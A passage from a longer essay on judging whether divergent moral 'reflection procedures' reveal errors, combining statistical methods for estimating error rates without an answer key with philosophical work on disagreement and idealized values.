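A procedure's margin, 1 − 2e, is the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The left-hand side is a pair's agreement margin, the share of questions on which the two procedures agree minus the share on which they disagree. Each pair's agreement margin is the product of the two procedures' margins. Three procedures form three pairs, so one can solve for the margin of each procedure.

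Suppose there is no answer key, but A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The agreement margins are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's margin: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A's margin is therefore 0.9, and its error rate is 5%. Dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives B a margin of 0.8 and an error rate of 10%, and dividing 0.54 by 0.9 gives C a margin of 0.6 and an error rate of 20%.

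Investigators can then use the error rates to judge which procedure is probably wrong in a particular disagreement. When C dissents alone, either C is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.171, or C is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.004. C is therefore wrong about 98% of the time when it dissents alone. By the same calculation, A is right 35% of the time when it dissents alone, often enough that investigators should not simply side with the majority.

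Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, used the same identity to estimate how much each informant knows about their own culture when the anthropologist doesn't know the right answers. Batchelder and Romney (1988) called the general problem *Test theory without an answer key*. To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge, and estimated how many answers each student knew using only the matches between students' answers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores, but were slightly too high, implying an average error rate of 23% when the real one was about 25%.

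The calculation is sensitive to sampling error. With 200 questions, chance will often move an agreement rate by three percentage points. If B and C agreed on 71% of questions instead of 74%, A's estimated error rate would fall from 5% to about 2%. At 68%, A's estimated margin would exceed 1, which is impossible. A list of 100 questions of value, as in the earlier example, would be too short for precise estimates even if every assumption held.

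### When procedures lean towards yes or no

The three-way calculation requires errors to be independent across the whole list. They aren't independent if the procedures all lean towards yes, because the procedures will then tend to err together on questions whose right answer is no. A more general approach gives each procedure one error rate for questions whose right answer is yes and another for the rest, and assumes errors are independent within each group of questions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) showed how to recover accuracies from how the answers of several yes-or-no classifiers vary together.

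Suppose each procedure has one error rate on questions whose right answer is yes and another on questions whose right answer is no. Two procedures then have four unknown error rates, and the share of questions whose right answer is yes is a fifth unknown. A table of their joint answers gives only three independent numbers, which is too few even if their errors are independent. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem for medical tests by using two groups of people with different rates of disease. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, the two tables give six independent numbers for six unknowns. They applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Researchers who had tried both tests on patients with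 laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found 3.0% and 3.3%.

In principle, we could test two reflection procedures in the same way by running both on two lists of questions. The lists would need different proportions of yes answers, and each procedure would need to have the same error rates on both lists. The second condition is hard to defend. A list of unfamiliar cases, for example, might have a different proportion of yes answers, but it would probably also be harder.

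### The mirror solution

The squared margin of 0.81 in the example has two square roots, 0.9 and −0.9. Taking −0.9 gives A an error rate of 95%, and the same divisions then give B 90% and C 80%. These error rates produce the same agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74%, because the product of two negative margins is positive.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether the procedures are mostly right or mostly wrong. If the right answer to every yes-or-no question were reversed, correct answers would become errors and errors would become correct, but the procedures would still give the same answers and agree at the same rates. Adding more procedures would not help, because their answers would not change either.

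Hui and Walter noted the same ambiguity in their tests and ruled out the mirror solution by assuming that the standard test had some practical value. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, ruled it out by requiring every error rate to be below 50%, which they considered very reasonable for their classifiers. The three-procedure calculation only requires knowing that one procedure is right more often than not, because the sign of one margin determines the signs of the others. For reflection procedures, this assumption is plausible on questions such as whether to frame an innocent person, but less secure on disputed questions.

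### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, two procedures can disagree and both be wrong. At least one must still be wrong whenever they disagree, so the disagreement rate D remains a lower bound on e1 + e2, the sum of their error rates.

If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, agreement is better evidence of correctness when there are more options. With two options and error rates of 10%, 1.2% of agreed answers are wrong. With five options, the share is only 0.3%, because two procedures that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer only a quarter of the time. More options also help rule out the mirror solution, in which both procedures are mostly wrong. Two procedures that were always wrong, each choosing at random among four wrong answers, would agree on only 25% of questions, so mostly wrong procedures could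 not explain an agreement rate of 80%.

However, real errors may cluster on one tempting answer. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Kohli's figures imply that the models gave different wrong answers on 22 of these, which would have signaled an error, and the same wrong answer on the other 29. About half of the models' mistakes on the 51 questions came from choosing "contradiction" too readily.

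Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for questions with several options, which they developed to study errors in patients' records. The method starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority answer to each question. For each possible correct answer, it uses the key to estimate how often each observer gives each option. It then uses those rates to revise the key, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This can handle an observer who confuses two answers but rarely gets a third wrong. The basic method depends on independent errors, because a mistake that many observers share will enter the first key and make those observers look reliable.

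### When some procedures share errors

The three-procedure calculation can give badly wrong error rates when the procedures' errors aren't independent. Suppose A, B and C each err on 10% of questions. C's errors are independent of the others', but A's and B's have a correlation of 0.5. A and B then agree on 91% of questions, and each agrees with C on 82%. The formula gives error rates of 4.7% for A and B and 14.7% for C. C appears about three times as unreliable as the others, although it differs from them only in that its errors are independent of theirs. An investigator who trusted these figures would discount C, the only procedure of the three that could expose the errors A and B share.

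With only three procedures, we can't detect the problem, because three error rates can fit the three agreement rates in this example perfectly. A fourth procedure provides a partial test. Four procedures have six agreement rates but only four error rates, so if all errors are independent, the agreement margin for A and B times the margin for C and D must equal the margin for A and C times the margin for B and D. A mismatch too large to be due to chance would show that some errors are related.

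Correlated errors are common but not universal. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports no convincing evidence of them among several methods of reading one genetic variant. By contrast, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell studied a system that sorted phrases from web pages into categories such as rivers and foods. Its designers had worked hard to make its classifiers err independently, for example by basing one on spelling and another on the surrounding words, but the errors were still far from independent. On average, the rate at which two classifiers erred together differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times the expected rate.

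Adding classifiers still leaves too few equations to solve for the error rates. For N classifiers, Platanios and colleagues counted 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more. Each agreement rate gives one equation, but there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each single classifier and one for each group that can fail together. There are therefore always N fewer equations than unknowns. Three classifiers give four equations with seven unknowns, and ten give 1,013 equations with 1,023 unknowns.

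They solved this by choosing, from all the error rates that fit the observed agreements, the set that made errors as independent as possible. This worked well on the web phrases, where estimates for individual classifiers were off by an average of half a percentage point, compared with 2.8 points for three of the classifiers under strict independence. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the average error in the estimates was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. These results show that agreement rates can be informative when errors are only partly related, but they depend on the most independent explanation being close to the true one.

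### A reversal that all the procedures share

Suppose A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Now add a common flaw that reverses all three answers on a randomly chosen tenth of the questions. Reversing two answers doesn't change whether they match, so the rate of agreement between each pair stays the same, as does the rate at which all three agree.

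The flaw changes a procedure's error rate from e to 0.9·e + 0.1·(1 − e), which equals 0.1 + 0.8·e. The three error rates rise to 14%, 18% and 26%, but the formula still returns 5%, 10% and 20%. An analyst who used the formula's figures would expect a majority vote of the three procedures to be wrong 3.3% of the time, when it would really be wrong 12.6% of the time.

If the same flaw affects every procedure, adding more procedures would make the estimates more confident but no more accurate. Suppose a false answer key matches the true one except on the reversed tenth of questions. Scored against the false key, the flawed procedures would perform exactly as sound procedures would against the true key. As more procedures join, their consensus would therefore approach the false key, and its error rate would approach 10% rather than zero. Choosing the explanation that makes errors look most independent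 would also fail, because errors look perfectly independent under the false key and the method would select it over the true one. The same holds for questions with several options, as long as the flaw replaces each answer with another in the same way for every procedure and never merges two different answers into one.

Real data contain less tidy versions of this example. In Romney and colleagues' test, the consensus of 41 students was right on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most of the students wrongly accepted. Romney and colleagues conceded that no one can guard against such errors completely.

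*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects cases in which researchers later compared such estimates with a trustworthy answer key. In one, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. Comparing their answers suggested that 2.1% of those who had received one denied it in reply to the first question, but the registrar's records showed that 26.2% had. Presumably, people who had forgotten a bad grade or preferred not to mention it denied it whatever the wording. In another case, comparing three hearing tests gave an estimated false-positive rate of 12.9% for the first test, when the true rate was 40.1%.

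Spencer, extending a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains that these methods treat as the truth whatever hidden yes-or-no classification best accounts for the agreement. Under fairly general conditions, error rates measured against that classification are never higher than the real ones. The bias therefore tends to make a set of procedures look more accurate than it is.

### Information from outside the comparison

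*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if errors may depend on each other in any way, a panel's answers alone cannot narrow down the share of questions whose right answer is yes. A panel whose answers have no connection with the truth could produce any observed pattern of answers, whatever the true share. Without outside evidence about accuracy, the pattern therefore fits every share from 0 to 100%. Assuming that a true yes never makes yes answers less likely doesn't help, because the unconnected panel satisfies that condition too.

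Outside evidence about one procedure's error rate also limits the possible error rates of the others. If B is wrong on a question, then either A is also wrong or the two disagree, so e2 is at most e1 + D. Suppose A and B disagree on 18% of questions, and outside evidence shows that A errs on no more than 10%. B's error rate must then be between 8% and 28%, however their errors are related. Without the evidence about A, B's error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

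According to a National Institutes of Health summary of research by Albert and Dodd, estimates of diagnostic error depend heavily on what analysts assume about the relation between tests, and the data can rarely settle which assumption is right. But when the true diagnosis was available for even a small percentage of cases, the choice of assumption hardly mattered. This remedy is harder to apply to reflection procedures, because known answers exist only for uncontroversial questions.

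Logical connections between questions can also expose an error that every procedure shares. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used the fact that answers which violate a known constraint must include a mistake. If A, B and C all permit diverting the trolley and all accept the principle that forbids it, each has made at least one error even though they agree. On a list of closely linked questions, a flaw that reversed a random tenth of the answers would probably cause many such contradictions, while a mistaken principle applied consistently might not cause any.

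## Whether divergence shows an error or the lack of a single answer

The error-rate calculations took for granted that each question has one right answer. Anyone who reads a divergence as a sign of error relies on the same assumption, and on another that is easier to overlook. The full argument has three premises:

1. Procedures A and B address the same question.
2. That question has exactly one right answer.
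3. A and B give different answers to it.

If two reflection procedures give different answers to the same question, and that question has exactly one right answer, then at least one of the answers is wrong. Repeat runs and a common answer format can establish that the answers differ. Whether the procedures address the same question, and whether it has exactly one right answer, are philosophical matters that counting answers cannot settle. Two procedures can differ without either making a mistake if they address different questions or if their shared question has several equally good answers.

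A question can lack a single right answer and still have wrong ones. Equal shares and shares according to need might both be defensible ways to divide an inheritance among three children, while leaving everything to the tallest child would be an error.

### Whether the procedures address the same question

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argues that a disagreement needs a common subject and the possibility of being wrong about it. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and one that makes as many pencils as possible will act differently, but they don't disagree about anything. It is harder to tell whether two people share a subject. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Bob could be wrong by his own standards, perhaps because he has false beliefs about what fetuses perceive, or because a religious upbringing that he now considers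 irrelevant still biases his judgment. But neither of them can inspect everything they mean by "wrong", so they could also be mistaken in thinking that they mean the same thing. Yudkowsky recommends treating the question as a shared one until there is evidence that it isn't.

Reflection procedures can disagree because their designers may aim at different targets. One procedure might idealize a single person, another might extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and a third, designed by a moral realist, might look for moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If the first procedure favours adding a happy life and the second does not, both could be correct about their own targets.

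When the teams agree on the wording, they can fix this by naming the target. Two procedures can both investigate the question "Would Anna, after sound reflection, favour adding the happy life?" Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, makes the general point while defending the view that people's reasons depend on their own desires. People who want different things can still debate what Anna has reason to do, because there is a fact about what Anna would want after proper deliberation, just as there is a fact about how red wine affects the body.

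Even then, the teams need to decide what counts as the same answer. If two people each conclude "I should have the larger slice of cake", they want the same thing for themselves, but they can't both get it. If both conclude that Anna, one of the two, should have it, they want the same outcome, but only Anna wants the cake for herself. Teams that compare outcomes will find divergence in the first case and agreement in the second, while teams that compare what each person wants for themselves will find the opposite.

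A deeper difficulty arises if a specification defines its own target. Suppose "what Anna values" means "what procedure A would produce for Anna". Then A cannot be wrong as long as its team carries it out faithfully, and B, which works differently, answers a different question. A and B can disagree only about something that neither team defines, and whether any such thing exists depends on what values are.

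### If moral truth is independent of reflection

Moral realism gives the most direct support for a single right answer. If moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks, then when two procedures disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong. Critics have often cited the extent of moral disagreement as an argument against realism. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, tentatively concludes that disagreement is a less serious problem than many philosophers think, and suspects that it looks worse than it is partly because people conflate several different arguments.

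Realism doesn't guarantee that every question has an answer. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) defends a realist view but holds that some normative questions are indeterminate, meaning they have no answer. A realist could therefore accept that some divergences between procedures don't indicate an error.

Realists also differ over whether divergence would be evidence against realism. According to Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the only kind of naturalist realism that matters in practice is a prediction that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would converge after ideal reflection. Widespread divergence between well-run procedures would count against that prediction. Realists who think even ideal reasoners could miss the truth don't make this prediction, so they can attribute any amount of divergence to error.

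### Ideal observers who disagree

Kawall notes that philosophers have attributed ideal observer theories to David Hume and Adam Smith, and names Roderick Firth's 1952 article as perhaps the best-known explicit defence. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that *any* ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake, and is calm and consistent. These traits don't obviously guarantee that two such observers would react alike. Richard Brandt, who favoured the approach early in his career, raised this objection against Firth.

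Whether conflicting verdicts are false depends on the theory used to interpret them. By Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If one approved and another disapproved, the act would be neither right nor wrong. Observers who had called it "right" and "wrong" would both have spoken falsely, though neither had reasoned badly. Some philosophers of art who build on Hume's essay about taste hold instead that when ideal critics disagree about a work, the disputed judgment is neither true nor false. A third option is to make rightness relative to each observer, in which case both are correct and the disagreement is only apparent.

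The philosopher Michael Smith tried to rule out such splits. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that nobody has a reason to do anything unless fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines the options adequately, isn't depressed or apathetic, and tries to make their desires coherent. He worried that without convergence, what is desirable for someone would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which seemed too arbitrary to justify anything.

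Matters of taste look like a counterexample to Smith's convergence, since more reasoning is unlikely to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that a person's preference can be part of their circumstances, so someone who prefers beer can agree that a good wine bar would be worth a visit if they preferred wine. Sobel accepts this reply for drinks but argues that fully rational people would still have to converge on a great deal else. The philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished tastes from ideals. A person who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it in any situation where they like it, but a person who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. People disagree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals. Some treat dressing well as a taste and others as an ideal for themselves, without thinking that everyone must share it.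 For Smith's convergence to occur, fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are ideals and about every one of those ideals.

Sobel adds that convergence can be thicker or thinner. Perhaps every rational person wants to live a good life and avoid mistakes. That much agreement is easy to expect but would not answer the question about the happy life, or many others on a list of 100. A cross-check needs agreement on specific questions, where optimism is hardest to justify. *Converging on values* (1999) likewise gives several reasons for pessimism about Smith's hypothesis.

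Thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that the book was wrong about what makes our basic desires open to criticism and that its approach was a dead end. Smith still defends objective morality, but now starts from what it is to be an agent, that is, a part of the world that can know things and act on its desires. He argues that every reflective agent is subject to certain moral requirements. If that argument works, some questions have a single right answer whether or not anyone's reflection converges on it.

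### Why idealize at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch asks what entitles people who base value on desire to look at idealized desires instead of actual ones. Sobel recounts the central example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism so that it tells you the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to improve it. Similarly, Enoch argues, it makes sense to give someone more information and a clearer head if they are trying to detect an independent truth about value. If their desires create the value, the improvement looks like a device for getting answers the theorist already wanted.

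Sobel replies that idealization serves another purpose, which is to give people an accurate picture of what each option would be like. An ice cream company that wants to know which flavour someone likes best will have them cleanse their palate between samples, taste each flavour when equally hungry, and try the flavours in different orders. We can see the point of these precautions without knowing the person's favourite in advance, because otherwise the person might be reacting to a lingering taste of toothpaste rather than to the ice cream. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option.

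This reply gives investigators a standard of error that doesn't assume moral realism. If A's answer about the happy life depended on a false impression of what that life would be like, A went wrong. But if A and B both had an accurate picture and reacted to it differently, Sobel's rationale for idealizing gives no further reason to call either answer mistaken.

An accurate picture of every option may also be unattainable. Sobel pointed out earlier that nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone. How an option seems depends on what came before it, so two idealizations that cover the same options in a different order may give different pictures of them.

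Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of the rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, makes plain. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) is still answering critics on why one should prefer idealized desires to actual ones.

### The galaxy-sized Joe

Idealizing subjectivism makes a single answer possible without moral realism if one idealization of each person is privileged. Joe Carlsmith long treated the view as his best guess about ethics, but came to doubt that any one idealization is privileged.

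Carlsmith starts by imagining a paperclip-maximising robot with a slot in its program where the programmers wrote its goal. Engineers could make this robot cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to make sure the goal had not changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealization is meant to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the right idealization produces, so nobody can test an idealization by checking whether it preserved them.

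Full information seems the least controversial requirement for an idealized self, but no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe presents his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce among microscopic mirrors, computing something for which the present Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious, or he may have become an alien whose values have nothing to do with the present Joe's. Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a fact about which is true.

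There could also be many galaxy Joes. Two of them might learn the same facts, read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with different values. Ordinary lives are path-dependent too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, follows her to Delaware for her medical residency, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. More information might not remove this path dependence. If the facts a person has now don't determine how to weigh two things they value for their own sake, it is unclear why all the facts would.

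Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If procedure A has an altruist read the novel and procedure B does not, the procedures will diverge on many questions. After A, the person will regard the novel as a revelation, while after B, they will regard it as brainwashing. Investigators would know exactly what caused the divergence but not whether it was an error.

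Asking which procedure the person endorses may not settle this. Anna may currently have no settled view about how to reflect, or her view may change with something as irrelevant as the weather. Even a settled view could be mistaken, and she might reasonably reconsider it if she learned that it would make her give up something she loves. Asking what she would endorse after reflecting is circular because it requires first choosing a procedure for that reflection, just as it would be circular to define the best voting system as the one that the best voting system would select.

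A person's approval of a procedure after going through it is particularly weak evidence that the procedure is right, as Gloor's candy example showed. Whatever values a procedure gives Anna, even a wish to maximise paperclips, she will be glad that she went through it, so A and B can give opposite answers and she would approve of whichever one she had used. Further rounds of checking don't obviously help, because each round is another process that could be mistaken.

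As a fallback, Carlsmith hopes that many procedures converge and tolerates the indeterminacy if they don't. Many useful concepts are vague. Some people are bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair it takes. Few of Carlsmith's possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of them reject an aim, pursuing it would be a mistake even though they disagree about much else.

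A cross-check can apply this idea to each question separately. If one procedure recommends the bricks and every other plausible procedure rejects them, that procedure has probably failed, even if other questions on the list have no single answer. It is uncertain how many questions would show such a consensus. In Freivogel's simulations, every sentence was accepted in some equilibria and rejected in others. However, the simulated reasoners could start from any judgments, while people start with much in common.

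### Pitfalls and judgment calls

Gloor reaches a similar position in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* through the idea of under-defined values. A person's values are under-defined if, even given every fact about the person, there is no uniquely correct way to identify what they value. Such a person might still feel unsure at the end of reflection, or they might finish each run with firm convictions that differ between runs because of small changes in the procedure. Only the second case produces a conspicuous divergence. A procedure that records "open" when the person remains undecided would reveal the first case, but one that requires a yes or no would hide it.

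Gloor compares doing good to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter can both be fit despite having different bodies, because fitness can mean more than one thing. A marathon runner needn't think that sprinters have misunderstood fitness. Gloor thinks that altruism also allows several defensible interpretations, especially on unfamiliar subjects such as population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off they should be. The happy-life question is a question in population ethics.

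Divergence can still be informative about error, because Gloor also distinguishes two ways in which the details of a procedure affect its result. Pitfalls are failures that a sufficiently careful person could in theory avoid. Someone might have a breakdown in the strange surroundings, or lock in values on impulse to get the process over with. They might begin an experiment on the value of pleasure, spend centuries in simulated bliss and forget its purpose. Judgment calls are choices that nobody can avoid, such as whether to reflect alone. Divergence that comes from a pitfall reflects an error, but if it comes from a judgment call it may be a false alarm, because each designer had to choose something and neither choice was wrong.

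The boundary between judgment calls and pitfalls is less sharp than a cross-check would need. Gloor lists the unavoidable influence of an AI adviser's wording as a judgment call, and the subtle pressure an AI assistant might exert while trying to be neutral as a pitfall. These could be the same influence at different strengths. Gloor is also unsure how much avoidable failures should count when people compare reflection with trusting their existing convictions, since people who are fallible now would probably be fallible inside the procedure too.

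Gloor argues that a person who already has a conviction worth orienting their life around can lose something by deferring to reflection, even when there is no single right answer. A different outcome would be a real loss to them, even if an outsider considered both defensible. Gloor therefore rejects the argument that people should always defer to reflection because they gain the right answer if procedures converge and lose nothing if they don't, since all outcomes are then equally good. That argument works for a person who has no firm view. But suppose Anna is firmly committed to creating happy lives, and procedure A supports this commitment while procedure B does not. Learning that neither procedure made an error would not make her indifferent between them.

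### Updating on one divergence

Investigators can interpret a divergence without first deciding whether the question has a single answer. They can start with a degree of confidence that it does and revise that confidence.

Suppose they are 70% confident that the happy-life question has a single right answer. If it does, and A and B each err independently on 10% of such questions, the two will diverge with a probability of 18%. If it doesn't, suppose that each procedure is as likely to settle on yes as on no, so that they diverge with a probability of 50%. When A and B turn out to diverge, the two possible explanations have these probabilities:

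- a single right answer and a divergence: 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.126
- no single right answer and a divergence: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150

The revised confidence in a single answer is 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.150), or 46%. On these assumptions, the divergence is slightly more likely to reflect the lack of a single answer than an error. If A and B had agreed, the confidence would have risen to 79%.

With the same figures, the minimum error rate derived from disagreement is too high. On a list of 100 questions, 70 of which have a single answer, one would expect about 12.6 divergences from errors and 15 from questions with no single answer. A reader who assumed that all 100 questions had a single answer would conclude from the total of 27.6 that the procedures err on at least 13.8% of the list on average, when each actually errs on only 7%.

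The more reliable the procedures are, the more a divergence between them suggests that the question has no single answer, because a mistake becomes a less likely explanation. If each procedure errs on 30% of the questions that have an answer, confidence that the question has a single answer is 66% after a divergence. If each errs on only 2%, that confidence falls to 15%.

The assumed 50% probability of divergence on questions with no single answer matters just as much. Designers with a similar education might lean the same way on such questions. If that reduced the probability to 10% while it stayed at 18% on other questions, a divergence would *raise* the confidence in a single answer to 81%. Investigators can't observe either probability directly, so the calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions an interpretation depends on.

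### Tests that might separate the two cases

Using more procedures can help show whether a right answer exists, but adding just one to a pair that disagrees does not. If A and B are equally reliable and give opposite answers, a third yes-or-no procedure must agree with one of them whether or not a right answer exists. Under the same assumptions as before, a two-to-one split leaves confidence that there is a right answer at 46%. If ten procedures have independent errors at a rate of 10%, a single dissenter is about 20 times as likely when there is a right answer as when each procedure in effect answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and it raises that confidence from 70% to 98%. A five-to-five split lowers it to about 1%. But ten procedures that share designers or assumptions would not justify such large changes.

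Repeat runs show which questions a procedure answers inconsistently, but the inconsistency could come from unreliable reflection or from under-defined values. If procedure A returns yes in every run and procedure B returns no in every run, the disagreement is still ambiguous, because both answers might be defensible or one procedure might have a flawed specification.

More thinking time should help if a divergence comes from an oversight. A reasoner who forgot an objection may find it given another year. If A then moves to B's answer and can say what it had missed, an error is the natural explanation. A divergence that survives is harder to interpret, because extra time doesn't remove a flaw in the specification, and a reasoner who has already formed convictions may use the time to defend them. More time can also create divergence if it brings more intuitions to accommodate, as extra intuitions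 did in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model.

Exchanging arguments is more revealing, provided the teams first record their original answers. If B's reasoner hears A's reasons, switches from no to yes, and can point to a step that was a mistake by the standards B had used all along, that is good evidence that B had erred. If the reasoner switches but can't point to such a mistake, the argument may have exploited a weakness in the reasoner. The exchange is therefore worth running in both directions. If A's reasoner switches to no after hearing B's case, while B's switches to yes after hearing A's, both are probably adopting whichever view they heard last. If both understand the other's case and keep their original answers, the question is more likely to be underdetermined, though two stubborn reasoners would behave the same way.

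Investigators get the most detail by finding the earliest step at which the two procedures diverged and asking what would have happened if each had followed the other's path from there. A false belief about the facts, an invalid inference or a forgotten consideration is an error on any of the theories above. If the procedures diverged because one designer gave more weight to simple principles and the other to judgments about cases, the difference looks more like a judgment call.

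Many cases will fall between a clear error and the lack of a single answer. Suppose A's answer about the happy life is yes because its reasoner pictured the child so vividly that nothing else seemed to matter. Firth's ideal observer is meant to imagine things vividly, so a follower of Firth might find nothing wrong so far. Another designer would say that the vividness kept the reasoner from weighing other considerations. Investigators can use the trace to see where to look, but they need a view about what good reflection is to classify what they find, and the designers of A and B may have disagreed about that.

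### What one procedure should make of another's answer

If A's reasoner learns B's answer before finishing, it has to decide how much weight to give that answer. Philosophers have studied this problem for individuals. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe the standard case as a dispute between peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. Some philosophers hold that peers who disagree should suspend judgment or move towards each other's view, while others hold that a person can sometimes justifiably keep their own view.

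If the question has one right answer, A's reasoner should become less confident on learning that B disagrees. Suppose A says yes, A and B are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A's reasoner should be 90% confident in yes before hearing from B and 50% confident after learning that B says no, since the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If A is right 95% of the time and B only 80%, A's reasoner should still be about 83% confident in yes after learning of the disagreement.

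Standing firm is easier to defend if the same evidence can support more than one conclusion. The claim that it can't is known as the uniqueness thesis, and Feldman and Warfield regard its truth as an open question. Even if the thesis is false, a question can still have only one right answer. Two detectives might reasonably suspect different people on the same evidence, although only one person committed the crime. A cross-check could therefore reveal a wrong answer that came from reasonable reflection, with no blunder for investigators to find.

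In the same volume, Thomas Kelly objects to automatically giving both sides equal weight. He argues that what someone should believe depends on their total evidence, which includes the original arguments as well as the fact that a peer disagrees. On that view, a reasoner in A who had argued soundly could be entitled to move less towards the other side than one who had argued badly. Adam Elga, also writing there, argues that a rule of always moving towards one's peers becomes incoherent when they disagree about the rule itself, so he exempts the topic of disagreement. Reflection procedures could easily run into this problem, because reasoners in A might conclude that moral questions have single answers while those in B conclude that many don't. The two groups would then disagree about how to interpret the divergence between their procedures.

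Ralph Wedgwood defends standing firm on moral questions. He argues that each person can rationally place a basic kind of trust in their own moral intuitions that they cannot place in anyone else's, so both sides of a dispute may be entitled to favour their own view. This could justify A's reasoner and B's reasoner in ignoring each other. It doesn't help a society that commissioned both procedures and has to compare them from outside, because neither reasoner's intuitions are the society's own.

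*Ideal Disagreement* (2010) considers two ideal reasoners, who are certain that they have made no mistake in their reasoning. Ordinarily, a peer's disagreement suggests that we have made a mistake by our own standards, because we use similar methods and the peer's answer is a sign of what we would have concluded if our thinking had worked properly. Disagreement between ideal reasoners doesn't suggest a mistake, because both already know that they haven't made one. An imagined disagreement isn't evidence of a mistake either, just as an imagined siren isn't evidence of a fire.

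No team will build a procedure that can be certain of its own reasoning, so a real divergence remains evidence of a possible error. That evidence is stronger when the procedures' standards match more closely. If procedures A and B were trying to apply much the same standards, B's answer is good evidence of what A should have produced. But if B began from a different conception of good reflection, its answer might be exactly what its own standards require, and then it is only weak evidence of whether A has failed by A's standards. The designs that differ most are also the least likely to share a flaw, so the independence that makes a cross-check valuable can also make disagreement harder to interpret.

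## What explained the differences when human panels and research teams worked in parallel

Nobody can yet consult a fully informed individual or an ideal deliberating assembly, but real groups have often answered the same question separately, and some organisers then tried to find out why the answers differed. In some of these experiments every group followed the same method, which is like repeating one procedure, while in others each group chose its own, which is closer to checking one procedure against another.

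### Panels that followed the same method

In the RAND appropriateness method, a panel of doctors decides which patients should have a medical treatment by rating its suitability for many described cases on a scale from 1 to 9. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the panel doesn't have to reach consensus. A median rating of 7 to 9 counts as appropriate, 4 to 6 as uncertain and 1 to 3 as inappropriate. A case with ratings at both ends of the scale can count as a disagreement.

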